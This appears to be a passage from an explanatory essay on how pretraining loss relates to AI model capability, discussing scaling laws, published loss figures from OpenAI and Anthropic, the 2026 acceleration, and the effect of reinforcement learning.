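The Kempner Institute's *Loss-to-Loss Prediction* attributes the surge in larger models partly to Jared Kaplan and colleagues, who found that performance depends predictably on model size (N) and the amount of training data (D). Developers can fit a formula for this relationship to small experiments and use it to forecast the loss of a much larger model before training it. But the formula's constants hold only for one training setup, and better data or a better network design can lower the loss with N and D unchanged. The formula also predicts only the loss, not what the model will be able to do.

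### Loss and benchmark scores

In *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024), Yuzhen Huang and colleagues compared the loss of about 30 publicly available base models, measured as the bits per character they needed to compress text, with the models' average scores on 12 benchmarks of knowledge, coding and mathematics. The relation was close to a straight line, with a correlation of about −0.95, so differences in loss accounted for roughly 90% of the variation in average scores. However, the models ranged from weak to strong, and almost any two measures of quality will be correlated across such a range.

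Du (2024) controlled for more of the differences between models. Transformers of different sizes, trained on different amounts of the same data, performed equally well on a variety of tasks when their pretraining loss was the same. On some tasks, the models did no better than random guessing until their loss fell below a threshold.

The way a task is scored could explain part of a threshold like this. If a problem takes ten steps and every step must be right, a model that is 80% accurate on each step solves 11% of problems, and one that is 95% accurate solves 60%. A steady improvement in the steps then looks like a sudden gain in ability. But all-or-nothing scoring can't be the whole explanation, because Du also found thresholds with measures that give credit for gradual improvement.

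The result holds for a fixed body of text, tokenizer and network design. Commercial models differ in all of these and in the training they receive after pretraining.

### From conversation to open problems in mathematics

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the losses of the company's base models since GPT-3.5. They were measured on OpenAI's own code, which it keeps out of the training data. The losses are log-perplexities, and the table shows them as perplexities, assuming natural logarithms, as is usual in machine learning.

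| Base model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Ability that OpenAI associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | Productive use of chain of thought |
| A 2026 model | 0.76 | 2.14 | Resolving open problems in mathematics |

In base 2, the first and last perplexities would be 1.99 and 1.69. With either base, they are far below the perplexity of about 13 that a model reached on ordinary text, because code has strict syntax and often repeats the same names. The drop in loss from 0.99 to 0.76 would make a compressed copy of the code about 23% shorter if the tokens stayed the same.

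OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematical problems for more than a year, and the groundbreaking results began when it switched to the model with a loss of 0.76. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss of around 0.68 to 0.70 but does not know what they will be, which makes his forecast hard to test.

The timing also doesn't prove that the lower loss led to the mathematical results. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, a post on the blog thezvi, points out that nearly everything about these models improves over time, so any two measures of progress will move together. The model that solved the problems was also trained further after its loss was measured.

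Pachocki lists several limits of loss as a measure of ability. The entropy floor is unknown, and the loss depends on the test data. For example, loss on code is a misleading guide to the general ability of GPT-2 and GPT-3, given the makeup of their training text. A chain of thought also greatly improves a model's results without lowering the loss.

Tokenizers also complicate the comparison. OpenAI introduced a new one with GPT-4o, and thezvi notes a concern that the published losses may not correct for the change. Suppose a piece of code takes 100 tokens at an average loss of 0.91, for a total of 91. If longer tokens reduce the count to 95 and the total loss stays the same, the average rises to 0.96. Without a correction, this rise could hide a real improvement. Two labs can compare losses directly if they use the same test data and tokenizer, as Microsoft did when it reported 0.819 for its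 MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's test set.

### The acceleration of 2026

Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed OpenAI's figures for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. In their fit of two straight lines, the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. A scaling law with fixed constants would predict a slowdown.

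The first line averages a very uneven period. Loss fell by 0.08 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, a drop that would take more than three and a half years at 0.022 a year. It then hardly changed for almost three years, apart from a dip with the larger GPT-4.5. So part of the contrast in 2026 is between rapid progress and an unusually long plateau.

gw (2026) argued in *gw's Shortform*, on the discussion site LessWrong, that the simplest explanation for the acceleration is a backlog of research. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 as the product of two years of research. The company could then have applied all of that research at once, with much more computing power. OpenAI similarly attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term investments in research and computing, and only a smaller part to automation,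 although AI contributed to the design of its most recent models.

Anthropic's experience also suggests that improved methods matter more than the size of a single training run. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train, well below outside estimates.

Gains in ability did not speed up at the same time as the fall in loss. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into a single scale, and Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on it began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, when OpenAI's loss was in the middle of its plateau. When the loss began to fall quickly in 2026, the index did not speed up to the same degree, as METR also observed.

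### Equal loss, unequal ability

Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, published the losses of Anthropic's own models in December 2026. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) called loss an excellent research tool for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but disagreed with Pachocki's proposal to base shared limits on AI development partly on loss.

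His main evidence is a set of models with almost the same loss and very different abilities. The table gives the numbers reported by the Chinese technology publication 机器之心 in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The scores are from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch index. Each company measures loss on its own data, so losses are comparable only within a company.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
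|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

From GPT-4o to o3, the score rose by 22 points while the loss fell by only 0.002. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points less. Unlike GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, o1 and o3 had extensive reinforcement learning to reason before answering. Of the two models without that training, GPT-4.5 had the lower loss and scored 10 points higher. So the table is consistent with loss mattering a good deal among models with similar later training.

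Later Claude models follow the same broad pattern. Fable 5 had a loss of 0.250 and a score of 169.9, Fable 5.2 had 0.237 and 179.4, and an internal model from November 2026 had 0.225 and 186.3. But an internal model from August scored slightly lower than Opus 5.5 (175.8 against 177.4) despite having a lower loss (0.238 against 0.243).

Kaplan concludes that loss tends to give a lower bound on a model's abilities but not an upper bound. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* gives an extreme example of why there is no upper bound. A model that never outputs the letter Z has infinite perplexity on ordinary text, yet it could be arbitrarily capable.

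Ivanov also estimated how much of recent progress happens without any change in loss. He took 19 reasoning models with published parameters, released between January 2025 and July 2026, and measured the perplexity of their base models on text from after their training data ended. He then fitted a formula that predicts a model's score on the Epoch index from its base model's log-perplexity and its own release date:

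score ≈ a + b × log-perplexity + c × date.

This formula accounted for 90% of the variation in the scores. The value of c was 6.9 points a year, so if two models had equally good base models, the one released a year later would be expected to score 6.9 points higher. The best models of this kind improved by 13.3 points a year overall, so about 52% of that rate (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%) was possible without a change in perplexity.

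The result hardly changed when Ivanov measured perplexity on web text instead of code. This partly answers the philosopher Toby Ord's objection to OpenAI's figures, that newer models may predict code better simply because their developers trained them on more of it. Ivanov is unsure whether the estimate applies to the leading companies' unpublished models. Besides reinforcement learning, the date also stands for everything else that improved outside pretraining, including how long models reason before they answer.

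### What reinforcement learning changes

In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, such as a mathematical problem, usually by writing a chain of thought and then an answer. A program or another model scores the attempt. Training then adjusts the parameters to make the tokens in successful attempts more likely and those in unsuccessful attempts less likely. The model has no reference text to match, so training reinforces any chain of thought that leads to a high score.

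Pretraining loss stays the same because developers measure it on the base model, before this stage begins. Measuring it again afterwards would not help much, because a model that has learned to avoid mistakes may be worse at predicting human writing, which contains them.

A large gain in ability can also correspond to very small changes in the probabilities. Suppose a base model solves a problem in 5% of its attempts, each about 1,000 tokens long. If training makes every successful attempt 18 times as likely, the success rate becomes 90%. A factor of 18 is 4.2 bits for the whole attempt, or about 0.004 bits per token, which is less than the 0.017 bits per token gained from following proofs in the earlier example.

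Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning adds new structure to a network or draws out structure that pretraining built. OpenAI takes the second view, describing it as one of several ways to elicit latent abilities. The base model in the example would have a 96% chance of solving the problem at least once in 64 attempts, so it already had the ability to solve it. Karvonen's chess network is a real case of hidden ability, since adding a single vector to its activations made it play much better after a random opening, with no further training.

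The example is less convincing for problems that the base model would practically never solve. If a proof needs 20 steps and the model finds each with a probability of one in ten, it will succeed about once in 10²⁰ attempts. Reinforcement learning can reward only what a model does, so it could not start with this proof. But it could start with proofs of two or three steps, and the trained model would then make attempts that the base model would not have made. After many rounds, the model might reliably do something that was negligibly rare at the start, so calling that ability latent would explain little.

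A base model's success rate therefore can't settle the question. A more direct test would be to trace how the model computes the same answer before and after reinforcement learning. If the same circuits produced the answer both times, reinforcement learning would mostly have changed when the model uses them.

The timing of progress at different companies suggests that reinforcement learning had a large effect. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread that began in 2024, nostalgebraist points out that the acceleration in the Epoch index in 2024 came from OpenAI's models alone, around the time OpenAI introduced reasoning models. Progress in Anthropic's models accelerated by a similar factor, about two, in late 2025. Nostalgebraist suggests that both accelerations came from large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, which Anthropic adopted later. Others attribute Anthropic's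 acceleration to help from AI coding agents, and the benchmark data can't distinguish between the two explanations.

The boundary between pretraining and reinforcement learning may also become less clear. 机器之心 reports Kaplan's warning that a company facing a limit on pretraining loss could move ordinary next-token prediction into reinforcement learning. The published loss would then not reflect some of what the model had learned by predicting text.

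### Loss and internal computation

These figures link loss to behaviour, and none comes from looking inside a network. They broadly support premise 2, because models with lower loss can usually do harder things when their later training is similar. But an average loss doesn't show which tokens improved or which method a network uses, such as the Clock or Pizza algorithm.

According to 机器之心, OpenAI found that models can do more tasks without a chain of thought as loss falls, and Kaplan accepts this finding. When a model answers without writing any steps, the intermediate results can exist only in its activations. Models with lower loss therefore seem to do more of the work internally, as one would expect given the argument from hard text. The extra work could be a coherent procedure or a larger collection of heuristics, and counting completed tasks would not distinguish between them.
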